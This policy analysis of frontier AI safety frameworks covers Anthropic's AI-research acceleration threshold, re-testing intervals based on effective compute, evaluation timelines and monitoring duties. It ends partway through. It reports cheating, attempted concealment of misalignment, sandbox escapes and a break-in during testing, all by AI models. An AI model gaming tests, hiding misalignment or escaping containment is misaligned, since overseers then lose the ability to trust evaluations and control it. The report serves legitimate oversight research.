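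A stricter reading compares Anthropic's pace with what it would be today if nobody there used AI. On METR's estimates, that would be about 1.2 times its old pace. Doubling it would mean reaching 2.4 times the old pace, or about 36 points a year on Anthropic's index instead of 29. On these figures, Anthropic was working only about 1.7 times as fast in October as it would have been without AI.

According to Benzinga, the August report compared Anthropic's pace with the pace it would have without AI, which suits the stricter reading. But the policy also requires that automation plausibly account for a large part of the doubling. That condition would add almost nothing under the stricter reading, because AI would account for all of the doubling by definition. It makes more sense if the comparison is with the old trend.

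So the declaration was either up to 17 weeks late or somewhat early. On the stricter reading, Anthropic had not yet observed a doubling in November. It could declare one only because it expected its future models to bring it about, and this is the reason the company gave.

### Why it is hard to recognise a doubled rate in time

Testers can examine a single model to check whether it can do something, but they have to compare several models to measure a rate of progress. No system card can therefore show whether a company has doubled that rate.

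The faster trend dates from October 2025, so a company that required a full year of evidence could not have declared the threshold met before October 2026. If only observed evidence counts, Anthropic's declaration came within about six weeks of the earliest possible date.

Projecting the trend forward could have given an answer sooner, but the evidence in the spring was ambiguous. By April 2026, six months of the faster trend should have put Anthropic's newest models about 7 points above the old trend, well beyond the error in a single score, but a one-time jump at Mythos Preview would have looked much the same. The cause was also unclear, which mattered because the threshold doesn't count a doubling that comes mainly from more staff or more computation.

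The threshold has requirements about the pace, its cause and the likelihood of further acceleration, and each becomes clear at a different time. A company that waits for firm evidence on all three will declare when the last of it arrives. For Anthropic, that was probably the evidence about the cause, because AI's share of the work kept growing through the summer. Without the requirement about cause, a company could declare earlier, but one that had only bought more chips could also meet the threshold.

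### The case for declaring by projection

Much of the record suggests that the November determination served the policy's purpose. People still ran Anthropic's research, and METR had judged the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models to be low. The determination therefore came well before the situation the threshold is meant to prevent, though some weeks after the pace had doubled.

The word "expect" in Anthropic's policy also mattered. If the threshold had counted only observed progress, the company could have pointed out in November that the best public estimate, 1.9x, was still below 2x, and waited for the next few models. Instead, Anthropic declared the threshold met though no current model met it, during a share offering worth up to $64.4 billion, when news of a safety threshold was unwelcome.

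This case is weakest in August. The wording that allows for expectations took effect on 8 July, a week before the risk report's coverage ended. Anthropic had private figures that implied 1.97x, and believed its models were helping to sustain the faster trends. A slight further rise would have taken the figure past 2x. If the company had asked in August what it expected from its next models, it might have declared the threshold met 88 days earlier.

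Anthropic could answer that 1.97x came from one indicator among several, and that most researchers who saw the evidence doubted the threshold had already been crossed. But those doubts don't address whether to expect a crossing soon, which a policy that relies on expectations has to consider separately.

A forecast also needs a date and a probability before anyone can check it. Without them, a company that believes AI will eventually double its pace would meet the threshold as soon as it wrote the policy, and a company that wanted more time could keep postponing the predicted doubling. Zinner points out that Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which future models it refers to, how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing them.

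Declaring too early would do less harm than declaring too late. If Anthropic's next models improve more slowly than it expects, the company will have taken some precautions early, and it can revise its determination. If it had waited and the pace had kept rising, it could not have recovered the lost time. This is a reason to declare on the basis of a forecast, provided someone later checks how accurate the forecasts were. METR could do this without publishing anything Anthropic considers sensitive, by comparing the forecasts it has already seen with the scores the models eventually get.

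## Re-testing by effective compute when better algorithms drive progress

Anthropic published its two 2026 risk reports about six months apart. Its first policy had tied the time between safety tests to how fast its models' effective compute was growing, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar rules. Such a rule brings tests sooner when development speeds up, but only if the company can measure the growth. That gets harder as more of the growth comes from better methods rather than extra chips.

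### What effective compute measures

Effective compute is the computation a developer used to train a model, converted into the amount an older method would have needed for the same result:

$$E = C \times A$$

Here *C* is the computation the developer actually used, and *A* is the efficiency of its methods compared with the older ones. If the older method needs 100 units of computation to reach some score and a new one needs 25, *A* is 4, and a 200-unit training run with the new method counts as 800 units of effective compute. In an example from the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic combines a 3x increase in computation with a 3x increase in efficiency to get a 9x rise in effective compute in a year. Two such years would give an 81x rise.

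Developers chose this measure because of scaling laws, which let researchers predict fairly well how performance improves with a model's size, data and computation. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, estimated that a sixfold rise in effective compute goes with a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. That fits the common practice of increasing a model's size and its training data in proportion, since computation then grows with the square of the size. A developer also knows roughly how much computation a run will use, so it can schedule tests in advance, including some partway through the run, and apply the rule to models it never releases.

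### The original rules and what became of them

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also promised to test every three months to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The other two companies chose different steps.

| Developer | First rule | Later versions |
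|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: every 4x, and every three months | October 2024: every 4x, or six months of accumulated improvements after pretraining. Since February 2026: no step, but a risk report every three to six months |
| OpenAI | 2023: every 2x | Version 2 (2025): no step |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: every 6x, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | April 2026: no fixed step, but an assessment before a new model's first release and checks on later versions |

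Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 still included some timetable for testing, though a timetable can be as loose as "before deployment".

After a year, Anthropic extended its time limit for re-testing from three months to six, because the shorter limit had pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. It had finished its most recent tests three days late and thought the delay had improved the results. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (Responsible Scaling Policy), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, called the new rule weaker. It also objected that Anthropic would only check "routinely" whether a new round was due, and called for a firm promise of full tests at least every six months.

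Anthropic admitted that some of its earlier tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's capability, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. In the comments under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team conceded that the tests had significantly understated the models' abilities, but added that the models were so far below the thresholds that better technique wouldn't have taken them over. Anthropic can no longer rely on that margin for AI research, since Claude had roughly reached the cut-off scores by February 2026.

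### How long a step lasts

If effective compute grows *g*-fold in a year, the time it takes to rise *k*-fold is

$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

The table applies this to the three original steps. The first column of results uses Anthropic's 2025 estimate of 35x a year. Doubling the pace squares the yearly growth, to about 1,225x.

| Step | 35x a year | Twice that pace | Five times that pace |
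|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI) | 2.3 months | 1.2 months | 0.5 months |
| 4x (Anthropic) | 4.7 months | 2.3 months | 0.9 months |
| 6x (Google DeepMind) | 6.0 months | 3.0 months | 1.2 months |

At the old pace, Anthropic's three-month limit usually arrived before a 4x increase in effective compute, so the 4x threshold mattered mainly for unusually large training runs. At twice the pace, effective compute grows 4x in about ten weeks, which is before the three-month limit. The hypothetical developer from earlier sections, whose tests also take about ten weeks, would finish one round just as the next fell due.

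The step also has to fit within the safety buffer, which is the growth in effective compute between the result that raises an alarm and the capability the developer fears. Google DeepMind planned a 6x buffer, the same size as its step. Anthropic combined a 6x buffer with a 4x step, which left room for 1.5x growth while the next round of tests ran. That growth takes about six weeks at 35x a year and three weeks at twice the pace. If testing took ten weeks, effective compute would double at the slower pace and almost quadruple at the faster one, so Anthropic would have needed a buffer of about 8x or 16x, respectively.

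In practice nobody could set a buffer that exactly. Anthropic disclosed that in one field it had based the 6x buffer on observation and rough predictions, not on tests designed to establish it. It dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to support confident predictions. It saw little risk in this as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

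### When better methods supply the growth

A developer can calculate one factor in the formula, the compute it used, from its records of how many chips it ran and for how long. It must estimate the other, the efficiency of its methods, for example by training small models with the old methods and the new ones and comparing them. The result can depend on scale, as the comparison between the Transformer and the LSTM showed.

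Of Anthropic's 35x annual growth in effective compute, computation contributed 4.2x and better methods the other 8.4x. Computation, the part that can be counted, made up about 40% of the growth on the logarithmic scale that the interval formula uses. Anthropic's progress then roughly doubled, and METR ruled out faster growth in computation as the cause. If effective compute now grew 1,225x a year while computation still grew 4.2x, methods would have to be improving about 290x a year, and computation's share would fall to 20%. The 290x is only an illustration, because METR measured the doubling on a capability index rather than in effective compute.

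A company that underestimates the gain from its methods will test too late. Suppose its progress has doubled in this way but it still assumes that effective compute grows 35x a year. It will test every 4.7 months, expecting effective compute to have risen fourfold, when it has actually risen 16-fold.

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3x to about 60x a year. The next table shows how long effective compute takes to grow 4x under several of these estimates, assuming computation grows 4.2x a year.

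| Yearly gain from better methods | Where the figure comes from | Time for a 4x rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure for algorithmic efficiency | 6.6 months |
| About 6x | The 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use | 5.1 months |
| 8.4x | Anthropic's 2025 policy, including gains after pretraining | 4.7 months |
| 60x | The computation later models need to match an earlier model's score | 3.0 months |

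The interval between tests depends on the logarithm of growth in effective compute, so a 20-fold disagreement about algorithmic progress changes it only about twofold. That is still enough to move the schedule from fewer than two rounds of tests a year to four.

The 60x figure also differs from the others because it measures how much less computation is needed to catch up with an earlier model. Some of the models it starts from, including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, probably made up for inefficient methods with very large amounts of computation, so later models could match them with much less. Without them, the figure would probably be closer to the lower estimates. Catching up matters for predicting how soon a second company could build a dangerous model, but a developer deciding when to retest its own models needs to know how far its own methods have improved.

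### Gains that don't convert

Researchers have usually measured efficiency by how well a model predicts text, which misses most of what reinforcement learning adds to a reasoning model. METR faced this problem when it surveyed forecasters for *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). It defined effective compute by the judgement of an imaginary panel of experts, who would compare models' economic value using benchmarks and other evidence. That definition was good enough for a survey question, but an engineer couldn't use it to work out when a test is due.

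In the same 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%. Little more than a year later, METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged up to 3x, although on a different measure.

Benchmark scores can't be reliably converted into effective compute either. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a 4x rise in effective compute corresponds to about 9 points on Epoch AI's index. The best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year, which would mean effective compute grew only about 9x a year. Anthropic's figure of 35x a year may be too high, or the index may miss much of what the newer methods add. At 9x a year, a 4x rise takes more than seven months, compared with 4.7 months at 35x.

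A company can also make a system more capable without further training by taking the best of several attempts, giving the model better software tools or letting it spend more computation on each answer. These gains don't raise effective compute as developers usually calculate it.

The time limits in the original rules were meant to catch such gains, but faster progress makes these limits ambiguous too. Google DeepMind's "3 months of fine-tuning progress" could mean three calendar months, which would contain twice as much improvement if the pace doubled. It could also mean the amount of improvement that three months used to bring, which would take about six weeks at twice the pace. To use this second reading, the company would have to know that its pace had doubled.

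### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind do now

Each of Anthropic's risk reports describes its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. At twice the old pace, effective compute grows about sixfold in three months and 35-fold in six, so it can grow far more during the longest permitted gap between reports than any of the original steps allowed.

Each newly released model comes with a system card, and Anthropic's main releases in 2026 were a median of 48 days apart. That is less time than a 4x increase in effective compute would take, even at twice the old pace of growth, so the old rule would have added little for released models. By dropping the rule, Anthropic gave up a promise to test in the middle of training runs and a fixed timetable for testing models that stay inside the company.

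It now promises to publish an analysis of one of those internal models within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has publicly analysed. That determination can come well after staff begin using the model, and the policy sets no deadline for making it.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reviews the rewritten policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also fears that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep. The old testing rules are a fair example of such promises, since Anthropic broke its three-month limit within a year and couldn't demonstrate its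 buffer in every field.

Google DeepMind has also moved from a number to a judgement in deciding when to re-test. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company promises a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. After each later round of training, it checks whether the new version is materially more capable, using evidence such as benchmark scores and the model's size and origin. It repeats the full assessment before releasing the new version if the added capability could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe.

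This approach can catch gains from reinforcement learning that effective compute would miss. Google DeepMind also says it may test more often, or lower the scores that raise an alarm, if fast progress makes its safety buffer inadequate, but it does not commit to either. It guarantees an assessment only if it releases a model externally, so a model that only Google's staff use could wait longer for one, although the company says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate".

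### Other triggers for a new test

A developer could instead retest whenever its best score on a capability index rises by a set amount. This would count gains from chips, algorithms or reinforcement learning without anyone having to identify the source. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd weighed several possible causes after Anthropic's Mythos jumped ahead on Epoch's index, from an unusually large training run to faster research with AI's help. The causes imply different rates of progress to the next model, but the jump would be a reason to test Mythos under any of them.

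Re-testing whenever the index rises by a set amount has its own gaps. The developer can't schedule a test in advance because it must first have a model to score. A 4-point rise, which used to take Anthropic about 14 weeks, is only twice the error in a single score, so some tests would come too early or too late. Because the index is an average, it can barely move while one dangerous skill, such as planning a biological attack, improves a lot. Outsiders who applied the rule would start late because they can score only released models.

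A time limit is the easiest rule to check. Anthropic's three-day overrun was a clear breach, and establishing it required no estimate of algorithmic progress. However, a fixed limit does not adjust for the pace of research. At five times the old pace, effective compute could rise more than 7,000-fold in six months.

The third option is to test a model before staff start using it for research, which targets the feedback loop directly. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was a check of this kind. Deciding which uses should trigger the test is harder. Anthropic's current policy guarantees that its risk reports will cover any internal model deployed for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". But Anthropic's progress doubled while people still ran the research, so a trigger set at full autonomy could have missed the whole acceleration. Anthropic can cover other models at its own discretion,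 as it did with Model 2 in August.

Counting any use by research staff would solve this problem, but it would require a test for nearly every version they try. It would still miss a model that becomes more capable after entering use, for instance because engineers connect it to better tools. It would also miss a model that someone steals before the staff start using it.

Since each trigger misses something different, a company could use several and test at whichever came first, as Anthropic did in 2023 with its 4x step and its time limit. This would mean more testing, and Anthropic found in 2024 that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods. At twice the old pace of progress, the 4x step alone would require five rounds a year.

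## Testing steps that depend on people and the calendar

A developer running five rounds of tests a year would have about ten weeks for each. Computers can do part of the work overnight, but other parts depend on people. Someone has to invent the tasks, skilled workers have to attempt them so that testers know how hard they are, and volunteers in a trial need time to learn. The table lists the steps of a full dangerous capability assessment. Developers rarely publish a timetable for all of them, so the durations come from separate cases, and the last column is a rough judgement.

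| Step | Documented duration | What AI could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Designing tasks | Months, for METR's RE-Bench | Drafting and debugging tasks, but not deciding what to test |
| Timing human experts | At least as long as the task itself | Nothing, unless testers accept estimates |
| Eliciting and measuring the model's best performance | One to two weeks or more at METR | Most of it |
| Red-teaming, in which experts probe the model by hand | Two or three days to about two and a half months | Known kinds of attack |
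| Trials with human participants | Eight weeks of sessions, then six months to publication | Data analysis |
| Outside review | Three working days to four weeks before a release, and nine weeks for METR's review of a risk report | Reading records |
| Decision | 24 hours for staff use of Mythos Preview, otherwise seldom public | Summarising evidence |

### Running and timing the tasks

Running a model through a set of tasks is one of the quicker steps. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers first connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes the results back. They adjust the scaffold on a few practice tasks to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. Then they run the model six separate times on every task, for roughly 1,000 runs in all. These runs should finish in about a day, but the whole process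 takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repair and several people review the runs that look like cheating.

METR also has to know how long each task takes a skilled person, so it pays professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can and averages the successful times. Each task is one connected piece of work that can't be split, so adding people doesn't shorten the time needed for a task. A two-hour task takes an afternoon, while a 270-hour task would take one person almost seven 40-hour weeks. This step gets slower as models improve, because METR needs longer tasks to distinguish the best models.

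METR ran short of long tasks during 2026. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR acknowledged at the time that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks. Fourteen weeks later, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

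The next problem was cheating. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the answer. The model's time horizon depends on what METR does with these runs:

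- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual method, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40).
- If METR discards them, it has no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate is 71 hours (13 to 11,400).
- If they count as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours.

The highest of the three figures is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every 89 days, as METR estimated in January, that gap represents more than a year of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

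METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical level, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This reasoning is sensible for a model that continues the trend, but it would be a poor way to detect one that departs from it.

### A trial with 153 novices

Uplift trials take the longest of these steps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

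The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a modified virus, and measuring RNA. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to pick their own materials from a list that included useless ones. Assessors didn't know who had used AI.

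Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks, which was the main measure, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.759). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked by Hong and colleagues. After seeing the low success rates, they added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

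The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since participants had just four hours of training with the models, and later systems make fewer mistakes in analysing DNA sequences.

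Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. By the same strict count of main releases as before, seven frontier models had come out in between:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September)
- Gemini 3 Pro (18 November)
- Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November)
- GPT-5.2 (11 December)
- GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 (both 5 February)
- Grok 4.20 (17 February)

By the time the public could read how much the models helped the volunteers, all three companies in the trial had replaced those models. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro the day after publication.

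Faster analysis and writing would shorten the six-month wait, and a company that ran its own trial could act on the results before publishing them. The eight weeks of sessions are harder to reduce. Most participants failed even with that much time, and Hong and colleagues suggest future trials may need to run longer.

### How much time outside testers get

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that outside evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often get much less. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen lists testing durations from system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 researched the list, with spot checks, and it covers only models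 for which someone disclosed a duration.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | About three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access seven days before release |
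| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

Only METR's access to GPT-5 came close to the European standard. The windows were already short in early 2025 and the testers differ, so the table doesn't show that testing time is shrinking. But some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now had far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

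Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses with tools they already have, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 for testing 12 days before release and declined to give a formal assessment, because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Longer windows also have drawbacks. The developer must assign staff to supervise the testers, the release may be delayed, and the model may change so much in 20 business days that the tested version no longer matches the released one.

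Axios reports that testers lack more than time. They often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much anyone can use it, so they can't run large tests in the days they have. Harder tests also use more computation. A company asked EquiStamp, which tests models for other organisations, to build a harder version of a hacking benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, says one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Buying 30 of them for a benchmark would cost $1.5 million to $3 million, before the cost of running any models.

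Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. For example, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's lawyers had to approve the published post, and the company had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

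Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, would have outside evaluators test models during training, because a misaligned model could do harm before it is released. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that month during a safety test. Testing during training would give evaluators more weeks, but the model would still be changing while they tested it.

### Test steps beside the re-testing intervals

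Anthropic's old fourfold rule called for a new round of tests about every 20 weeks at the old pace of progress, every ten weeks at twice that pace and every four weeks at five times that pace. Each figure in the table is the length of a step divided by one of these intervals, so a figure above 1 means the next round is due before the step ends.

| Step | Length | Old pace | Twice the pace | Five times the pace |
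|---|---|---|---|---|
| One METR measurement | 2 weeks | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Outside testing to the European standard | 4 weeks | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Timing one expert on a 270-hour task | 7 weeks | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Hong and colleagues' trial, sessions only | 8 weeks | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| The same trial, first session to publication | 34 weeks | 1.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 |

At twice the old pace, roughly what METR found at Anthropic, there is still time for every step except a trial that takes as long to publish as this one did. The trial would leave a developer only two weeks to analyse the data and make a decision, provided volunteers were ready to start on the day the model was. OpenAI and Anthropic released their 2026 models a median of seven to eight weeks apart, so a trial that began at one release would typically end around or after the next.

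If new models came at five times the old pace, outside testing under the European standard would take up the whole interval between them. A company could overlap rounds of testing, but it would then train or use each new model before it knew the results for the last one.

### Preparing tests before the model exists

Much of the slow work doesn't need the new model. Testers can design tasks, measure how long experts take on them, recruit volunteers and obtain ethical approval months ahead. They could also run a trial's comparison group early, since the new model doesn't affect what people learn using only the internet, though groups recruited at different times may differ in other ways. Once the model arrives, measurement, red-teaming and outside testing can run at the same time. Judging by documented testing periods, four weeks would be enough for all three.

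Tests prepared in advance go out of date. Researchers released the biology benchmark Lab-Bench in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about fixing laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts managed with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. METR's enlarged suite did not last much longer. If time horizons keep doubling every 89 days, testers whose longest useful task takes 16 hours today would need tasks of about 275 hours in a year, which take seven weeks to time. They would have to start building those tasks now, before anyone has seen the models they will test.

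Testers would also have to guess which skills will matter. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a new training method could produce a dangerous ability at the same time as the milder one that testers were watching for as a warning sign. The laboratory trial's designers made a smaller misjudgement when they overestimated how many novices would finish the tasks, even though they had consulted experts and run a pilot.

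Preparation saves the most time on skills that testers already understand, such as growing cells or reproducing a paper. For hacking, a stock of unpublished flaws loses value whenever a software maker finds and fixes one.

### Testing a level once, or assuming the capability

A developer doesn't need to repeat every test if a new model is no more capable than one it has already assessed. Anthropic made this argument in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, writing that the model wasn't more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. The EU code has a similar rule that lets a company skip outside evaluation of a model if it can show the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

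This saves work on minor releases, but the models that set a new record most need testing, and no earlier result covers them. Each of the 22 main releases of 2026 set a record for its developer.

An assessment of one model can also cover a stronger later model if it includes a margin based on a forecast of how fast models will improve. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further small improvements were unlikely to make AI research or uncontrolled self-copying dangerous. Three months later, METR relied on that judgement when it classed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk step, and it estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes to check that the model was on trend.

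Testers also examine how models behave. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 left its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, which the models' benchmark scores could not have shown. A developer that tests each level of ability once would therefore still have to test the behaviour of every model. Those tests are mostly automated and fast, so they are much less of a burden than repeating a trial.

METR has begun to assess companies as well as models, and carried out two company assessments in 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR on three questions: what their internal incidents show, whether their AI agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing, and how much AI is speeding up their research. For 2026 up to September, METR lists reports on only two individual models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Company assessments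 don't have to be finished before each model's release, but a model released between two assessments may go months without outside examination.

A developer can skip an eight-week trial of whether the model helps novices by assuming that it has the dangerous ability and putting the precautions in place. Anthropic does this for the lower of its two chemical and biological thresholds.

The developer does need to know whether the precautions work. Lawrence Chan told Transformer that the argument for safety changes from "the AI cannot do dangerous things" to saying that it can't do them under close watch. Redwood Research tests such claims with control evaluations, in which people look for ways round the safeguards on the model's behalf, then test whether the model can carry them out. Finding those ways also depends on people, but a failure is quick to recognise, and testers can practise on older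 models.

Wrongly assuming that a model has a dangerous capability can block legitimate work. If a developer had assumed in mid-2025 that its models substantially helped novices build viruses, it would have blocked biology questions from legitimate researchers over a gain too small for the trial to detect. That may still have been the right choice, because the trial didn't rule out a twofold gain. A company that assumes its model helps novices still has to test whether it can help experts make novel weapons, which requires harder tasks and testers who are harder to find.

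### Automating elicitation

Poor elicitation can hide most of what a model can do. In one benchmark that Barnett and Thiergart cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Other researchers gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. A scaffold is software, which AI agents are good at writing and testing, so they could plausibly shorten this step from days to hours. Anthropic's agents have already done similar trial-and-error work on alignment.

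AI also helps check the results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. METR expected extending this approach to more capable models to take considerable work. A year later, its reviewers could identify GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating but still couldn't get a reliable measurement from the remaining runs.

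More attempts can only raise the known minimum of what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way to tell when they have reached the maximum, and an automated search may stop finding improvements before it reaches that point. The choice of AI to run the tests also matters. The internal incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A developer that used a model to test that model's successor would need an independent check, and having people do it would use up part of the time saved.

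Automated elicitation would help little in trials with novices, because the result depends on what the participants themselves can get out of the model. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

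## What crossing a threshold requires, and how much time it buys

Testing helps only if a company acts on the results. The frameworks attach three kinds of duty to an AI research threshold: the company must hold back the next model, make current models safer while research continues, or only inform other people. The first kind gives the most time, but in 2026 those duties applied late or under conditions that may never arise.

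### Anthropic's plan

According to GovAI, Anthropic pledged in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. By 2025, Anthropic allowed itself to deploy or even store a model past a threshold only with the required safeguards. For AI R&D-4, it also required the written argument about misaligned models, which it called an "affirmative case".

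Version 3.0 dropped the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the AI research threshold, its own plan has five parts:

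- ambitious "moonshot" research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company logs all critical development work and AI searches the logs for security threats, misconduct by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with Claude's published principles
- systematic tests of Claude's alignment, including study of the model's internal workings
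- an in-house team that finds more ways round the safeguards than the outsiders whom the company pays to look for them
- risk reports on all of this, which at least one outside expert reviews

Anthropic had started or finished much of this before it declared the threshold met. It had launched the moonshot projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the fourth goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, with an automated system that it compared with its bounty programmes for biological weapons filters. Monitoring was also running by August, when, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform and software checked every action before the agent could carry it out. The software blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000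 that month.

An early threshold is meant to prompt early preparation, but that preparation meant the declaration itself changed little. The written case on misalignment had also become routine. In its August risk report, Anthropic based the argument on eight claims, the first being that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and included Claude's review of the argument.

The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer past the threshold should be able to argue that state-backed thieves, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. The scale ranks security by the attackers it can withstand. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and many insiders, and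 level 4 should stop most operations by leading states. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations on its own.

The next risk report is due by 14 February 2027, six months after the last. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of the board getting it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their review within 30 days. If the board received the report on the last permitted day, the review might not appear until late March, 19 weeks after the declaration.

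Some of the stronger duties may not apply yet. Anthropic attaches them to a "highly capable" model, meaning one it concludes has crossed the threshold. In November it declared the threshold met but did not name such a model, and Zinner quotes the company as still "evaluating the implications".

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

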